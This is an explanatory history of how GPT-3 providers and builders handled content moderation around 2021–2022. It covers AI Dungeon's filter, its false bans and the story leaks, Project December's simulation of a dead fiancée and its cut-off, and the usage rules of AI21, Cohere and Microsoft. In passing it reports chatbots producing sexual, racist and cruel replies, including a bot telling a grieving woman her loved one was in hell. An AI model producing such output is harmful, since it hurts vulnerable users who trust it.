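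Because people played for hours, even a fairly accurate filter would have annoyed a lot of them. Suppose it wrongly flagged 1 action in 500. The chance that a player who took 200 actions in an evening would get at least one false flag is

1 − 0.998^200 ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. The error rate here is invented, but it shows why an automatic penalty was a bad idea. Latitude's first version had one: an algorithm that banned players. Latitude later admitted that it had banned some of them by mistake.

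### Who read the private stories

Latitude also disclosed in its statement that it reviewed flagged text, including stories that players had never published, to improve its filter, enforce its rules and comply with the law. The company explained on the chat platform Discord that a moderator would stop reading if the filter seemed to have made a mistake, but might look through the player's other stories if the flag seemed correct.

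Walton told Vice that people looked at stories only in the "very few cases" that broke the rules. That can't be quite right, because someone had to read a wrongly flagged story to discover that it hadn't broken them. Latitude had about 20 employees, and Walton said that a developer did the reviewing. Latitude later said that it had to moderate stories manually to remain compliant with OpenAI. That requirement does not appear in the passages of the April statement that Vice and Utah Business quoted.

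For many players, the loss of privacy was worse than the false flags. One, who went by CabbieCat, had used AI Dungeon to deal with being sexually assaulted as a child, and valued being able to pause or edit a scene. A filter for this subject was quite likely to flag such a story and bring it to a stranger's attention. CabbieCat said the changes did not feel designed to protect victims like them, and compared the disclosure to learning that "there was a hidden camera in the bedroom all along."

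The game's rating on Google Play fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6 within about three weeks. Players posted so much on the game's unofficial Discord server that its moderators effectively closed it for a while so they could sleep. Some players worried about what Latitude would prohibit next. On the first day, one predicted that the company's enforcement would be "increasingly and arbitrarily expanded over time." The prediction was fairly accurate for OpenAI's rules, since in November OpenAI prohibited adult content in general.

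On 28 April, a security researcher who used the name AetherDevSecOps reported that outsiders could have read the stories too. *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021) describes a flaw that let anyone download unpublished stories in bulk, at about 1,000 requests a minute. The researcher had found the same flaw once before. Latitude fixed the flaw before the report came out, and the researcher deleted the data. AI Dungeon's *2021 API Vulnerability* dates the researcher's access to 15–19 April, a week before the filter appeared.

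A month later, someone posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories to the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor at Taskup, a company Latitude had never used. OpenAI's data-labelling vendor had hired Taskup, and the contractor's job was to help OpenAI identify sexual text involving children. According to Latitude, OpenAI had supplied some AI Dungeon stories for this work without Latitude's knowledge or permission. The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player, but never released it. Any such information may have come from real names and places the player had typed into a story.

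So a contractor could end up reading a player's private story after Latitude sent it to OpenAI, OpenAI sent it to the vendor, and the vendor used Taskup to label it. OpenAI later wrote in its paper on the Moderation endpoint that every customer whose data it had used for that classifier had consented. The Taskup labels may have been for another project, or OpenAI may have counted acceptance of its terms as consent. Either way, Latitude evidently had not understood that contractors were reading its players' stories.

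OpenAI stopped sending samples to the vendor. Latitude was slow to tell its players about the leak, and mainly blames the legal advice it received. It also says that OpenAI had to approve all its communications at the time and took longer than Latitude would have liked. If OpenAI already had this control in April, that may help explain why Latitude said so little while its players were leaving.

### Players, fine-tuning data and the base model

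To punish the right people, Latitude needed to know who had written the offending text. That was difficult because of how the game worked:

1. The player typed an action.
2. Latitude's software added it to the recent part of the story and sent both to the model.
3. The model wrote the next passage.
4. That passage became part of the story, and the software sent it back to the model along with the player's next action.

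A filter that checked everything sent to the model therefore also checked text the model had just written. An anonymous commenter on Techdirt's article said players were suspended for sending the AI's own text back to it. That comment is weak evidence, but according to AI Dungeon's own help page, some players were banned for content they didn't write.

Some players clearly wanted the prohibited stories and wrote prompts to get them. Others reported that the AI introduced sexual content without encouragement. Adler, who read much of this material at work, agrees that both happened. As in Philosopher AI's longer answers, one lapse by the model also made another more likely.

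Latitude was partly responsible for the model's tendencies. It had fine-tuned the model on its own data, in which players discovered unsafe material. Latitude admitted that it should have screened the data better. It then removed the material and trained a new model. But the AI kept producing unsafe content, and Latitude says it found on further review that OpenAI's base model "also contained unsafe data."

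Latitude doesn't say how it found this out. It could not inspect GPT-3's training text, so it may have inferred the problem from what the retrained model wrote. The inference is reasonable, given how much pornography is on the web, but it isn't conclusive, because the model can also pick up a theme from earlier in the player's story.

An experiment could have separated the three causes. Researchers could have had the base model, the original fine-tuned model and the retrained one each continue the same few thousand harmless openings, with no player involved. The base model's rate of prohibited content would be OpenAI's contribution, and any increase in the original fine-tuned model would be Latitude's. If the rate in real games was higher still, players were probably steering the model toward such content. Neither company appears to have published such a comparison.

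Even without those results, Latitude could see that automatic bans were unfair, because it already knew that the model sometimes introduced the content itself. Checking each new passage before showing it to the player would have stopped the content whether the player or the model had introduced it.

### What Adler's figure measured

Adler's essay includes a striking statistic. He writes that one analysis found that "more than 30 percent of players' conversations" were "explicitly lewd."

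The 30 percent figure is a share of conversations, so it doesn't show what share of players had lewd ones. If 100 players had ten conversations each and 300 of the 1,000 were lewd, those 300 could have come from 30 players who wrote nothing else or from all 100 players, with three each.

The figure also doesn't measure how many stories involved children. "Explicitly lewd" presumably covers sex between adults, which Latitude allowed and which may have accounted for nearly all of the figure. Adler doesn't name the people who did the analysis or say how they chose the conversations.

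They may not have worked at OpenAI. AetherDevSecOps had examined the leaked data and estimated that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit and about half were unsuitable for work. The first proportion is close to Adler's, and the researcher also used the word "lewd." If this was Adler's source, the number came from someone exploiting a security flaw in Latitude's system and not from OpenAI's monitoring. But the match could be a coincidence, because two people who counted the same game's stories should get similar results. (AetherDevSecOps also slipped from stories to people, and described the findings as "almost half of the userbase.")

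### Sending flagged requests elsewhere

In mid-August 2021, Latitude announced a new arrangement with OpenAI. Players would no longer be "blocked from playing when input triggers OpenAI's filter," Latitude wrote in a post quoted by Techdirt, because its own AI models would answer those requests. By August, OpenAI was evidently screening players' text with the filter, which Latitude had considered too restrictive in April.

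Under the new arrangement, a player's text still went through OpenAI's filter. GPT-3 continued the story if the text passed, and one of Latitude's models continued it more slowly if the text failed. Latitude's content policies still applied, but OpenAI's broader restrictions no longer interrupted the game. Latitude also ended manual moderation that month, after accepting the players' argument that it invaded their privacy.

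| What the player was writing | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless story that OpenAI's filter flagged | The game stopped | The story continued on Latitude's model |
| A sexual story about adults | The game stopped if OpenAI's filter flagged it | The story continued on Latitude's model |
| A sexual story involving children | Prohibited, with staff reading flagged stories | Prohibited, with Latitude relying on software |

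The change was clearly good for players with harmless stories. A slow reply is much better than a blocked game or a suspension, and nobody at Latitude would read their text to check whether the filter was wrong. Sexual stories about adults mostly moved to a model that wasn't OpenAI's. That solved the problem if OpenAI's objection was to its own model writing pornography, but not if the concern was that the stories could harm the people writing them.

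The effect on the stories that had started the dispute depended on Latitude's filter, which had performed badly in April and had received some adjustments since. Suppose players made 1,000 prohibited requests a week and OpenAI's filter caught 900. Before August, the game would have blocked those 900 and GPT-3 would have answered the other 100. After August, GPT-3 would still answer 100, so OpenAI's records would show no change, but the 900 would go to Latitude. If Latitude's filter stopped 600 of them, its model would answer the other 300, and the number of prohibited stories would rise from 100 to 400.

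These numbers are made up, and with a better filter at Latitude the total might barely have changed. The example still shows that OpenAI could not have judged the arrangement from its own traffic. Someone would have had to count prohibited stories on both companies' models before and after the change, and neither company seems to have released such counts. The August arrangement reduced the harm the filters were doing to players, but there is no good evidence that it reduced the number of prohibited stories.

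Some players had already left. Within days of Latitude's first announcement, more than 6,000 people joined the Discord server of NovelAI, a planned competitor that did not yet have even an early test version. NovelAI was building on GPT-Neo, an open-source model that OpenAI did not control. Most of the newcomers probably joined because of the privacy problems and false flags, since those were what players complained about. But any who wanted to write prohibited stories were moving to a model that anyone could download, so its makers could not cut off access and any filtering would be left to NovelAI.

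### Latitude's later design

Latitude eventually switched to a new main supplier, which it did not name in its account, and rebuilt its software so that it no longer depended on a single company. It also demanded stricter data protection from its suppliers.

AI Dungeon's newer filter checks the AI's writing. *How does content moderation work?* explains that the game generates several possible continuations for each action and shows the player one that passes. If none passes, the player gets an explanation and some ways to continue. Latitude doesn't issue flags or bans for anything in private, single-player stories, and no employee reads stories that reach the filter's limits. Published stories still have to follow community guidelines.

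False positives matter much less with this design. If the filter wrongly rejected 1 continuation in 10 and the game generated three, the chance of losing all three would be 0.1^3, or 1 in 1,000, if the errors were independent. The real chance would be higher because all three continue the same story, but the player still usually wouldn't notice a mistake. Latitude could therefore use a stricter filter than it could when a mistake might lead to someone losing their account.

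The disadvantage is that someone who wants a prohibited story can retry as often as they like without penalty. Latitude gave up identifying these players in order to leave everyone else alone. It encrypts stored stories but must decrypt the relevant text before sending it to the model, so players' privacy still depends partly on whichever supplier runs that model.

### OpenAI's policy on erotica

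The affair led OpenAI to adopt a much wider rule. Adler writes that after months of debate about users' freedom, the company prohibited erotic uses of its models. He says the problem was people's strong emotional attachments to chatbots, and that explicit exchanges could be dangerous for those with mental health difficulties. He also says the company lacked the tools to manage erotica safely, which is compatible with the more technical reason OpenAI published in November 2021.

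OpenAI's current usage policies prohibit sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and any sexualization of minors, but no longer list a general ban on erotica for adults. ChatGPT remains more restrictive. Altman announced in October 2025 that verified adults would be able to use it for erotica, but OpenAI had retreated from the plan by the following March, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). The Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that the feature still had no launch date in September 2026.

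## Project December: a chatbot refused on principle

Latitude kept its access to GPT-3 by accepting filters. Jason Rohrer, whose chatbot site Project December used the same model, rejected OpenAI's conditions and lost access in September 2021. Rohrer was an independent game designer who had released 19 games, mostly on his own. Visitors to his site could talk to a companion named Samantha or write their own characters, and one visitor created a simulation of his dead fiancée.

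### Making a base model take turns

Rohrer started with GPT-2, which anyone could download. On the podcast CodeNewbie, he said that long completions tended to drift off topic. For example, a recipe for banana cream pie might begin sensibly and end with a ground-up mouse. But if a person typed something after every sentence or two, the text stayed coherent for much longer.

A base model only continues a document, so Rohrer's software had to create the turns:

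1. The user wrote a seed, which consisted of a paragraph describing the two speakers and one sample line in the character's voice.
2. The user typed a message, and the software added it to the seed like a line in a script.
3. The model continued the script. It often went on to write the user's next line as well, which the software had to remove.
4. The software cleaned up stray characters and rejected any reply that exactly repeated the character's last line or the user's.
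5. The reply became part of the script, which went back to the model with the user's next message.

When the script exceeded the model's length limit, the oldest lines dropped out. If a user gave their name at the start, the character might be unable to repeat it ten minutes later.

Samantha, modeled on the AI assistant in the film *Her*, was warm and curious. Another of Rohrer's characters, C41N, wanted to destroy humanity. The same model generated both from different seed texts. Users could also create characters, and one user made about 125. OpenAI could have tested Samantha before approving the site, but not the characters that users would create afterwards.

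Two copies of the same character could also behave differently, because Rohrer set the model's temperature to 1. If a word has probability *p* at that setting, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). In Rohrer's example, the model chooses what someone peels in the kitchen: a banana (50 percent), an orange (25 percent) or an apple (12 percent). At a temperature of 1, the model picks each fruit with those odds. At 0.5, the probability of a banana rises to about 76 percent, and at 0 the model always picks the banana.

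An account cost $5 and came with 1,000 credits. A character running on GPT-3 used them six times as fast as one on GPT-2, so 100 credits bought only about 16 replies. GPT-3 was expensive for conversation because OpenAI charged for the prompt as well as the completion, and the prompt contained the conversation so far. Suppose every message and its reply add 50 tokens. Leaving out the seed, 16 exchanges would use

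50 × (1 + 2 + … + 16) = 6,800 tokens,

although the two sides had written only 800. At $60 per million tokens, that is about 41 cents, out of the 50 cents the user had paid.

Users chose how many credits to give a character before the chat began and could not add more. As the credits ran out, static filled the screen, and then the site declared the character dead. Rohrer wanted to control his costs, but he also liked the emotional effect. Mitchell (2022) argues in *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* that these deaths, along with the site's fictional 1982 computer terminal and sparse instructions, encouraged users to think critically about the technology. Mitchell also thinks they could make users feel emotionally connected to the characters, which was one of the concerns people had about the site.

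### The simulation of Jessica Pereira

Joshua Barbeau, a 33-year-old freelance writer in Ontario, tried the site in September 2020. He lived alone and had long struggled with anxiety and depression. His fiancée, Jessica Pereira, had died of liver disease eight years earlier. Fagone (2021) reported in the San Francisco Chronicle article *The Jessica Simulation* that Barbeau picked out a few of her old messages and spent an hour on the introductory paragraph, which described a conversation between him and her ghost. The first chat lasted about ten hours, with breaks for sleep.

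Some replies reminded Barbeau strongly of her, but others were nonsense. The bot called her youngest sister "our daughter" and, when he asked about her childhood nicknames, came up with "General Skankapop." He corrected it and carried on.

Fagone also credits the bot with accurate details that Barbeau hadn't programmed, such as how much Pereira loved walking. But Barbeau had mentioned the walks a moment earlier, and his message was in the prompt. Fagone later acknowledged, in Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica*, that Barbeau might have been subconsciously prompting the bot to give answers he wanted to hear.

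Over the next few months Barbeau felt calmer and less guilty about having outlived Pereira, which he partly attributed to the chats. He returned only for short conversations, partly to save the bot's remaining credits, and found that on most days he didn't need it. This is encouraging, but it is one man's account of his own recovery, and nobody can say how he would have felt without the bot or without a reporter who spent nine months taking an interest in Pereira.

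Barbeau told her family about the simulation only when the newspaper asked him for an interview. They agreed that he could take part. Her mother was glad if the chats had comforted him but did not want to talk to the bot herself. Her sister Amanda doubted that it was a healthy way to cope, and asked whether he would have to grieve all over again if the AI became unavailable.

### What OpenAI knew

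Project December got around OpenAI's system for choosing customers. One of Rohrer's Twitter followers had access to the GPT-3 beta and sent him the login, which he wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI had therefore approved the follower, not Rohrer, who was building the product. None of the accounts of Project December mentions an app review. Rohrer said on CodeNewbie that the site had existed only by "flying under OpenAI's radar."

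OpenAI had the conversations in its API traffic, but there is no sign that anyone there connected them to Rohrer's site during the site's first months. Fagone made the earliest documented contact when he asked OpenAI for an interview before his story ran on 23 July 2021, but a spokesperson did not make anyone available. Someone at the company, perhaps only in the press office, had therefore probably heard of the site before the public did.

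The article made Project December widely known, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. OpenAI raised concerns about the site within days of the article, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021). OpenAI may have been responding to the article, to Rohrer's request or to both.

### The conditions and the cut-off

OpenAI reportedly required Rohrer to stop users from making their own chatbots, to filter sensitive content and to monitor conversations. The monitoring requirement is the best documented, because Rohrer said on CodeNewbie, before he lost access, that OpenAI wanted him to record every conversation and flag some of them. Futurism's summary of an interview he gave to the technology site The Register also mentions an automated monitoring tool. The evidence for the other two requirements is thinner, but they fit the concern Futurism describes,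 that people would train chatbots to be racist or overtly sexual. They would also have brought the site closer to OpenAI's strict rules for chatbots.

Rohrer refused, and on 1 September 2021 he posted a screenshot of OpenAI's termination email, calling it Samantha's "death sentence." Gadgets 360 (2021) quotes a post from ten days later in which he claimed that OpenAI was searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any account that matched. OpenAI could certainly have run such a search, but Rohrer is the only source for the claim. The company did not respond to The Register's request for comment on the dispute.

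*The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025), a paper on simulations of the dead, gives a different reason for the cut-off. It describes OpenAI as worried about bots that imitate real people without their explicit consent, and calls the loss of access temporary. Futurism and Gadgets 360 reported neither detail at the time. OpenAI may well have noticed the site because of Barbeau's story but objected to a different use of it.

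### Project December without GPT-3

Rohrer had alternatives ready. The site had offered GPT-2 on rented servers from the start, and he had connected GPT-J, an open-source model from the research group EleutherAI, before the cut-off. Samantha ran on weaker models for a while before he shut the character down.

The site survived. According to *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, which relies on reporting from 2024, Project December "reinvented itself with its own models" and still sold simulations of the dead for a small fee. Rohrer probably ran or rented these models independently of OpenAI rather than training a large model from scratch, which would have been far beyond a one-person studio. It is unclear whether the site was still taking customers in late 2026.

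Rohrer, like Latitude, changed suppliers and could therefore continue without OpenAI. People could still have these conversations after the cut-off, but GPT-3 no longer wrote them and OpenAI could no longer see what they contained.

### Rohrer's case for private conversation

Rohrer thought adults should be free to talk to an AI for their own purposes. He told The Register that talking to an AI was "the most private conversation you can have," because no other person was involved. On CodeNewbie, he called OpenAI's monitoring demand a gross violation of privacy.

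Rohrer's behavior was mostly consistent with this. Project December stored some details about each character and the last part of its chat, about 200 words in Barbeau's case. He could retrieve this text but normally didn't look at it. When Fagone wanted to check that Barbeau's transcripts were genuine, Rohrer waited for Barbeau's permission before sharing anything.

But the conversations were less private than Rohrer suggested. Barbeau's most intimate messages had gone to OpenAI, which had no contract with him and by default used such data to improve its services. Rohrer could promise only that he would not read the chats himself, since he could not speak for OpenAI. His objection to further monitoring was still reasonable, given what had happened to AI Dungeon players' private stories only months earlier.

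The argument from consent works well for Barbeau, who had paid for the service and knew he was talking to software, but it is harder to apply to Pereira. In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) found no record that she had permitted such a simulation. They think Barbeau's closeness to her helped him judge whether the bot sounded right, but didn't settle whether he had the authority to create new words in her name. They also examined the public information about 53 services that memorialize or simulate dead people, and rated the details on consent or authority as thin for 51.

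Rohrer's wife raised another objection. She had thought of simulating the dead before he did, but kept the idea to herself because she knew he would try it. She thought a business built on the idea would exploit people's grief, though she did not say that Barbeau had done anything wrong. Rohrer replied that his site, unlike a medium, was honest about what it offered.

He was less careful about this at home. As an experiment, he once connected Project December to text messaging and created a character that believed it was the actor Ryan Gosling and had a crush on his wife. He gave her the number without telling her that an AI would answer. She soon realized it was one because the replies came too fast and never stopped. The joke was harmless, but it shows how easily someone could use the system on a person who hadn't agreed to talk to a machine.

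### OpenAI's fears

Because OpenAI did not explain itself publicly, its side of the argument is known mostly through Rohrer. On CodeNewbie he described two of the company's examples. In one, a depressed person asks the AI whether to kill themselves and follows its advice. In the other, someone asks how to vote. Rohrer found the second silly and told The Register that "the idea that these chatbots can be dangerous seems laughable."

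Rohrer trusted his chatbots to stay in character. He said Samantha was "never going to say anything positive about Hitler," but neither a seed nor a hidden prompt like Philosopher AI's could guarantee that. Earlier in the same interview he had said, more accurately, that Samantha would "very rarely" threaten humanity. According to Futurism, The Register also got racist and overtly sexual replies from Samantha, so OpenAI's fear of misuse was justified at least with respect to what the chatbot could write. None of these accounts documents a user being harmed by such replies.

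The site did attract people in distress. After reading about Barbeau, a woman named Christi Angel used it to simulate her first love, who had died after a coma. Angel was a devout Christian and hoped to hear that he was at peace, according to The Daily Beast's *It’s a Terrible Idea to Use AI to Resurrect the Dead*. The bot told her that he was in hell and, according to Engadget's *Sundance documentary Eternal You shows how AI companies are ‘resurrecting’ the dead*, insisted on it when she disagreed. It is not clear which model wrote this.

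A content filter might have let that reply through, because "I am in hell" contains no slur or threat and could describe a bad day at work. The reply was cruel because of who was reading it. Monitoring might have caught the conversation, but only after Angel had seen the reply. The ban on user-made characters would have prevented the reply, but also Barbeau's simulation.

Rohrer may have made such replies harder to dismiss. BFI's *Eternal You* quotes him saying in the same documentary that "the AI essentially has a mind of its own," and a grieving person who believes that has more reason to take a message from hell seriously.

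Barbeau clearly cared about the bot, but he didn't spend more and more time with it. He rationed his conversations and resolved never to create a second Jessica, partly because a new version might be unkind. OpenAI's decision to end Rohrer's access could cause the loss that Amanda Pereira had worried about, because anyone with credits left in a GPT-3 character presumably lost that character.

### Evidence on emotional reliance, 2025–2026

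OpenAI and Rohrer both had very little research to draw on in their arguments. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), a study of how people use simulations of the dead, found no earlier research on users' hands-on experience with them. A small study described in *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) suggests that emotional fit may matter more than perfect accuracy in making such a chatbot feel real. That matches the experience of Barbeau, who could forgive "General Skankapop" because the tone was right.

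The worst reports concern ordinary chatbots. *'Tell Everyone:' A Man Died by Suicide After Talking to ChatGPT* (Cole, 2026) covers the death of a 40-year-old man who had allegedly become emotionally reliant on OpenAI's own chatbot. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend.

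Cases like these make it hard to call the danger laughable. They also complicate Rohrer's defense of privacy. He valued conversations in which "you can't be judged." That freedom may be why someone tells a chatbot what they won't tell a friend, but other people can't help if they don't know.

Two deaths cannot show how common such reliance is, or whether the people would have survived if they had not used a chatbot. After GPT-5 launched in August 2025, Altman told Platformer that only "a very small percentage" of users had parasocial relationships (one-sided attachments) with OpenAI's models. He did not give an exact figure, and he has an obvious interest in a low one. For a chatbot with 100 million users, even 0.1 percent is 100,000 people.

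There is also evidence that losing a chatbot hurts users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, it assumed that nearly everyone would welcome the better model. Altman admitted to Platformer that the company had "screwed some things up" and had not considered how attached some users were to GPT-4o. *Character.AI insolvent*, an article in the German science magazine Spektrum, describes a serious loss for users when the company behind their AI companion goes bankrupt.

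## The rules of AI21, Cohere and Microsoft

Developers who disliked OpenAI's rules soon had other suppliers. In August 2021, the month before Rohrer lost his access, the Israeli company AI21 Labs opened AI21 Studio, where developers could build on its own language models. The Canadian startup Cohere sold a similar service, and in November Microsoft announced that it would offer GPT-3 on different terms from OpenAI's. These companies differed considerably in whom they let in and who had to check the text.

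### AI21: reach as the test

AI21's largest model, Jurassic-1 Jumbo, had 178 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. Anyone could join the open beta and start sending requests immediately, according to AI21 Labs' *Jurassic-1 Language Models and AI21 Studio* (2021). OpenAI still had a waitlist at the time.

AI21 let people sign up without screening but capped the amount of text they could generate. Four months after the trouble at AI Dungeon, AI21's co-chief executive, Shoham, said the company wanted to limit "the potential harms that have plagued others," which may well have been a criticism of OpenAI. A builder who wanted to serve production-scale traffic needed a custom model, and AI21 manually reviewed every application for one. Galley's programmers could therefore have had a prototype running the same afternoon and faced review only when the business grew, whereas OpenAI's rules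 required approval before they showed the output to more than five people.

AI21 also had usage guidelines. Builders had to disclose that a machine had written the text, and the guidelines drew a line between two kinds of bot. A builder could connect the model to a seven-person channel on Slack, the workplace chat service, and let it post freely. A Twitter bot was acceptable only if a human checked each post. (It is unclear exactly when AI21 adopted each of these rules.)

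Both bots might run on the same model with the same prompt. What differs is how many people one unchecked output can reach. If a fraction *p* of the bot's posts are offensive and each post has *N* readers, the expected number of people who see something offensive, per post, is

*p* × *N*

With *p* at 1 in 100, that is 0.07 people on the Slack channel and 500 for a Twitter account with 50,000 followers.

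But Galley would do just as badly by this measure. If it answered 50,000 subscribers separately, with the same error rate, 500 of them would also get an offensive reply. One reason to worry more about Twitter is that checking a single tweet takes far less time. Someone who spends ten seconds on it protects all 50,000 readers, whereas reading 50,000 separate replies at that speed would take about 139 hours. A rule based on reach puts human reviewers where each minute of their time does the most good. Another reason is that Galley's mistakes would arrive one at a time, so its programmers could fix the problem after the first few complaints. A bad tweet reaches everybody at once, and strangers can pass it on.

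OpenAI had banned tweet generators outright in February 2021 over the same worry. AI21's rule, which required a person to approve each post, allowed honest uses such as helping a shop write its announcements. It was also easier to abuse, because a propagandist could approve every post.

The account that posted Philosopher AI's essays on AskReddit would have broken both of AI21's rules, since it published unchecked text to a huge forum and passed for human. But a message's reach doesn't indicate how badly it can hurt a reader. When a Project December chatbot told Christi Angel that her first love was in hell, she was the only reader and already knew she was talking to software.

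### Cohere: approval for every use

Cohere's rules were closer to OpenAI's. Under its *Usage Guidelines*, every developer had to describe a use case and get it approved through an application process, which required a thorough understanding of the models and their limitations. The guidelines are undated, but some version was in force by 7 September 2022, when Cohere last updated its *Terms of Use* (2022), which required developers to follow them. Cohere did not publish how many applications it refused or how long it took to answer them.

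The list of forbidden uses was long, and parts of it were very broad. Cohere prohibited:

- perpetuating racism or sexism, "even if unintentional"
- belittling victims of serious harm, again even by accident
- distributing sexually explicit material or depictions of torture
- trying to influence political decisions or opinions
- profiling people by protected characteristics, or inferring those characteristics from their writing
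- tools that promote academic dishonesty

Unlike OpenAI's content rules, Cohere's made no allowance for accidental racism or sexism. Under a literal reading, a builder would break the rule the first time a reader saw a sexist sentence from the model, and no language model of the period could avoid producing one forever. Cohere presumably didn't intend to expel everyone, so builders had to guess which breaches it would act on.

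Cohere prohibited automated posting on social media and, unlike AI21, made no exception for small audiences. It also banned applications that did not disclose their use of automation. Builders could not present "raw generations" as the work of humans, publish supervised ones under false identities, or let one person use generated text to appear to be several independent people. The wording suggests that someone who had checked a generated text could publish it under their own name.

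Cohere asked builders to link to the relevant model card, a document describing a model's behavior and limits, and to explain how their application used the output. Builders also had to report apparent violations within 24 hours. People could attack the model to find its weaknesses if they reported any prohibited output immediately. That permission conflicts with the terms of September 2022, which prohibited "vulnerability, penetration or similar testing."

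Another odd clause in Cohere's terms forbade builders to "publish, market, advertise or in any way distribute the Content," which the terms defined to include text that the API provided. Under that definition, Galley could not have shown a subscriber a recipe. The clause was probably boilerplate written for a website, since Cohere obviously wanted customers to have products, and a customer's separate subscription agreement could override it. More serious restrictions barred customers from submitting text that impersonated anyone or, with narrow exceptions, contained information about an identifiable person. Barbeau's simulation of Jessica Pereira would probably have violated both.

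The same terms required the builder to monitor and control all activity on its account, and to cover Cohere's costs if the builder's use led to a legal claim. Cohere limited its own total liability to 100 Canadian dollars and could end a builder's access for any reason. It could also inspect customers' data to check that they were following the rules, and could share that data with third parties, some of whom might use it for their own purposes. AI Dungeon's players had already experienced the risks of private text passing through several companies. Cohere disclosed the sharing to its customers in writing, but their end users probably never saw the disclosure.

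According to Cohere's *Data Statement*, the company trained its text-generating models on a filtered dataset to reduce harmful output, which builders could not do themselves. The terms of September 2022 also refer to this statement. But Cohere's guidelines did not require builders to run a classifier on the models' output, so any harmful text the models still produced could go straight to the end user.

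### Microsoft: a filter inside the service

Microsoft offered GPT-3 through Azure, its cloud business, which rents computing power and software to other companies. When it announced the service in November 2021, in *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*, it limited access to invited customers who were planning "well-defined use cases." An application like Philosopher AI could hardly have met that condition. The service was still invitation-only in February 2022, and Microsoft stated in *OpenAI Service PREVIEW* that people without an invitation could apply to OpenAI instead.

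Microsoft began taking applications for access on 24 May 2022 and offered approved customers 25 of OpenAI's models (*Public preview*, 2022). Applicants had to show a well-defined use and follow Microsoft's principles for responsible AI, and many met the criteria by having people check the output before publication.

The used-car retailer CarMax, described in Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service helps customers accelerate innovation with large AI models*, is a good example of the customers that got access. It used GPT-3 to condense 100,000 customer reviews into 5,000 summaries, which people checked. If each check took two minutes, the work would take about 167 hours, or a month for one employee. Shoppers could wait a month for a summary, but a player in AI Dungeon needs a reply right away, so a rule that favors human review also favors products that don't have to respond immediately.

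The more original part of the service was its filter. In November 2021 Microsoft had promised tools with which customers could moderate requests and responses. By May 2022 it had built a filter for sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm content into the service. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a guide from 2024, explains the mechanism. Some of its sample replies carry timestamps from May 2022, so the basic design probably goes back to the preview. If Galley had run on Azure, a request would have gone like this:

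1. Galley's software sends Microsoft the prompt, including the subscriber's question.
2. Microsoft's classifiers check the prompt. If they find prohibited content, Galley gets an error message and no completion.
3. If the prompt passes, GPT-3 writes a completion and the classifiers check that as well.
4. If the completion passes, Galley receives it. If it fails, Galley normally receives an empty reply, marked to show that the filter stopped it.

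This filter did not need a separate request, so Galley's programmers could not forget to call it, as they could with OpenAI's classifiers. They still had to decide what to show the subscriber when nothing came back.

If the filter was down or took too long, however, Azure returned the completion anyway, with an error message in the reply indicating that the text had not been checked. The sample reply for this case is timestamped 11 May 2022. Software that ignored the message would have shown unfiltered text without the builder noticing, much as the JavaScript code on OpenAI's forum did when a request to the content filter failed. If Microsoft had withheld the text instead, every fault in the filter would have shut down its customers' applications. The filter has a similar weakness when an application displays text as the model writes it, because Azure stops only when it reaches prohibited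 content, and by then the end user has read the beginning.

A built-in filter also takes decisions away from the builder. Someone using OpenAI's classifier could ignore a label that made no sense, like the one on Osho's list of animals, but Azure's filter removed the text. Microsoft recognized the problem from the start. In November 2021 it promised adjustable filters, because language that suits a video game character may not suit a message to executives. In May 2022 it was still planning more customization. By 2024 customers could choose how severe content had to be before the filter blocked it, but they needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off.

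Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI for Azure, said that the company was judging only what its own system should generate, not what people could post online. TechTarget's *Microsoft invites access to Azure OpenAI Service, GPT-3* reported that she wanted Microsoft to avoid becoming the only gatekeeper for content. Her position is partly fair, since customers had their own reviewers, but a builder could add checks to Microsoft's more easily than remove them.

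Microsoft's filtering system also monitored the service for patterns of possible abuse. When it found one, Microsoft would work with the customer to investigate and, if necessary, block the abusive user. A response team could update the filters quickly, for example when a new racial slur appeared.

Microsoft kept its entry requirements much longer than OpenAI did. When it made Azure OpenAI Service generally available in January 2023, two months after OpenAI had stopped reviewing or registering applications, it still asked developers to apply and describe their use (Microsoft, *General availability of Azure OpenAI Service expands access*). In 2024 customers still had to register and attest to every use (Microsoft, *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*). Most no longer need to, but Microsoft still requires approval for changes to the filters or the abuse monitoring (Microsoft, *Limited access*).

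Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, also from 2024, prohibits companion and romantic chatbots, imitations of specific people without their explicit consent, and services that let end users create their own chatbots without oversight. Rohrer's site would have broken these rules. Databricks, a data company that offers OpenAI's models to its own customers, is also still wary of open-ended applications. Its *OpenAI high risk use case mitigation requirements* makes customers responsible for keeping chatbots to a topic.

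### The joint statement of June 2022

On 2 June 2022, nine days after Microsoft opened applications, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 published a joint statement, OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). It has three principles:

- **Prohibit misuse.** Providers should publish usage guidelines that forbid material harm, such as spam and fraud, and build systems to enforce them.
- **Mitigate unintentional harm.** They should evaluate their models, reduce bias in the training data, train models to behave more safely and document the weaknesses that remain.
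- **Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders.** They should build diverse teams, publish what they learn about safety and misuse, and treat everyone who works on the models with respect, including the people who label text.

Most of the statement is hard to disagree with, and the companies already did much of it. Under the statement, enforcement "may include" rate limits, content filtering, approval of applications before production, and monitoring. Because all of these are optional, AI21's open beta and Cohere's approval of every use are both consistent with it. OpenAI did not contradict the statement it had signed when it abolished its own app review five months later.

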